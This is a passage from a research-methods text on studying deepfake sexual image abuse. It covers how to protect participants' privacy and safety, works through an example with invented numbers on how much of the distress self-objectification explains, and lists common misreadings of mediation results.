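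Studying real victims can also harm them. Participants can answer a questionnaire without seeing the image again, so researchers should not ask them to upload it. If researchers find a fake image of a woman during an audit, she might first learn that it exists from their invitation to take part. They should agree beforehand with a victim support organisation on who will tell her, and keep telling her separate from recruitment.

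Researchers need to take particular care with privacy when the abuser may be a partner or classmate. An email with the subject "Your deepfake abuse survey" could put a woman in danger if her partner reads it. Hayes and colleagues' participants filled in the questionnaire in class under a teacher's supervision. That would be a poor setting for questions about fake nudes, because a participant might be sitting next to the person who made them.

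Dollimore and colleagues gave participants details of support organisations after each survey, and other researchers should do the same. Participants also need to be able to skip questions, but the most distressed women may skip the most, which could bias the results. Oliver and colleagues suspect they lost some of these women by leaving out incomplete answers. Researchers should keep partial answers and check whether the women who gave them were more distressed at the start of the study.

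### A worked example with two groups

Once researchers have estimated the total effect and the mediated share, they can calculate how much harm the theory explains in a whole population:

explained harm = number of people affected × average extra distress × mediated share

All the figures in this example are invented. In a town with 10,000 women, 400 know of a fake sexual image of themselves. Another 6,000 regularly see sexualised AI images of other women. Researchers have estimated how much the images have raised each group's distress, on a scale from 0 to 100.

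| | Depicted women | Viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Women affected | 400 (4%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Average extra distress | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Total extra distress | 4,000 points | 3,000 points |
| Mediated share | 10% | 50% |
| Explained by self-objectification | 400 points | 1,500 points |
| Not explained | 3,600 points | 1,500 points |

Self-objectification explains 1,900 of the 7,000 points, or 27 per cent. Averaging the share it explains for each woman across all 6,400 would give about 48 per cent, which is wrong because it gives a viewer's half a point as much weight as a depicted woman's ten points.

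Depicted women suffer more in total than viewers do, and each of them suffers 20 times as much as a viewer. An evaluator who counted only the harm the theory explains would wrongly conclude that viewers suffer almost four times as much in total as depicted women (1,500 points against 400). If the town spent its money on teaching women to worry less about their looks, it would leave most of the harm unaddressed.

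Uncertainty in the mediated shares also makes the result uncertain. If the share among depicted women could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent, self-objectification would explain between 21 and 39 per cent of the total harm. The evaluator should report this range.

Adding up points also involves a moral judgement, because it treats 20 viewers who each feel half a point worse as equal to one depicted woman who feels ten points worse, although the viewers may not notice the difference. The evaluator could also report how many women in each group become distressed enough to need treatment. If 120 depicted women and 30 viewers did, the case for helping depicted women first would be much clearer.

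### Errors of interpretation

The most dangerous mistake is to take low body surveillance as evidence that someone is unharmed. Even in the Canadian survey, where the theory had some success, surveillance did not account for most of the association between harassment and eating symptoms. If a woman had experienced one standard deviation more harassment than others but checked her looks no more than they did, we would still expect her eating symptoms to be 0.24 standard deviations higher.

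The mediated share can be negative if depicted women check their looks less because they have withdrawn from other people. Suppose checking less lowers their distress by 1 point, while fear and damage to their reputation raise it by 11. Their distress rises by 10 points overall, and the mediated share is −10 per cent. A company could still cite the lower surveillance as proof that its image generator is harmless.

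Other results are also easy to misread:

| Result | Wrong conclusion | Better interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The mediated share is 21 per cent | One in five women is harmed through self-objectification | Surveillance accounts for a fifth of the average association; the share does not count people |
| The direct effect is large | Most of the harm has nothing to do with objectification | Surveillance does not account for it, but metadehumanisation or fear of assault might |
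| The indirect effect is not significant | Self-objectification plays no part | The study may have been too small or its surveys badly timed |
| Surveillance explains 21 per cent and shame 41 per cent | Together they explain 62 per cent | The two overlap, so researchers must analyse them together |
| The mediated share is higher for viewers than for depicted women | Viewers suffer more | The share says nothing about severity |
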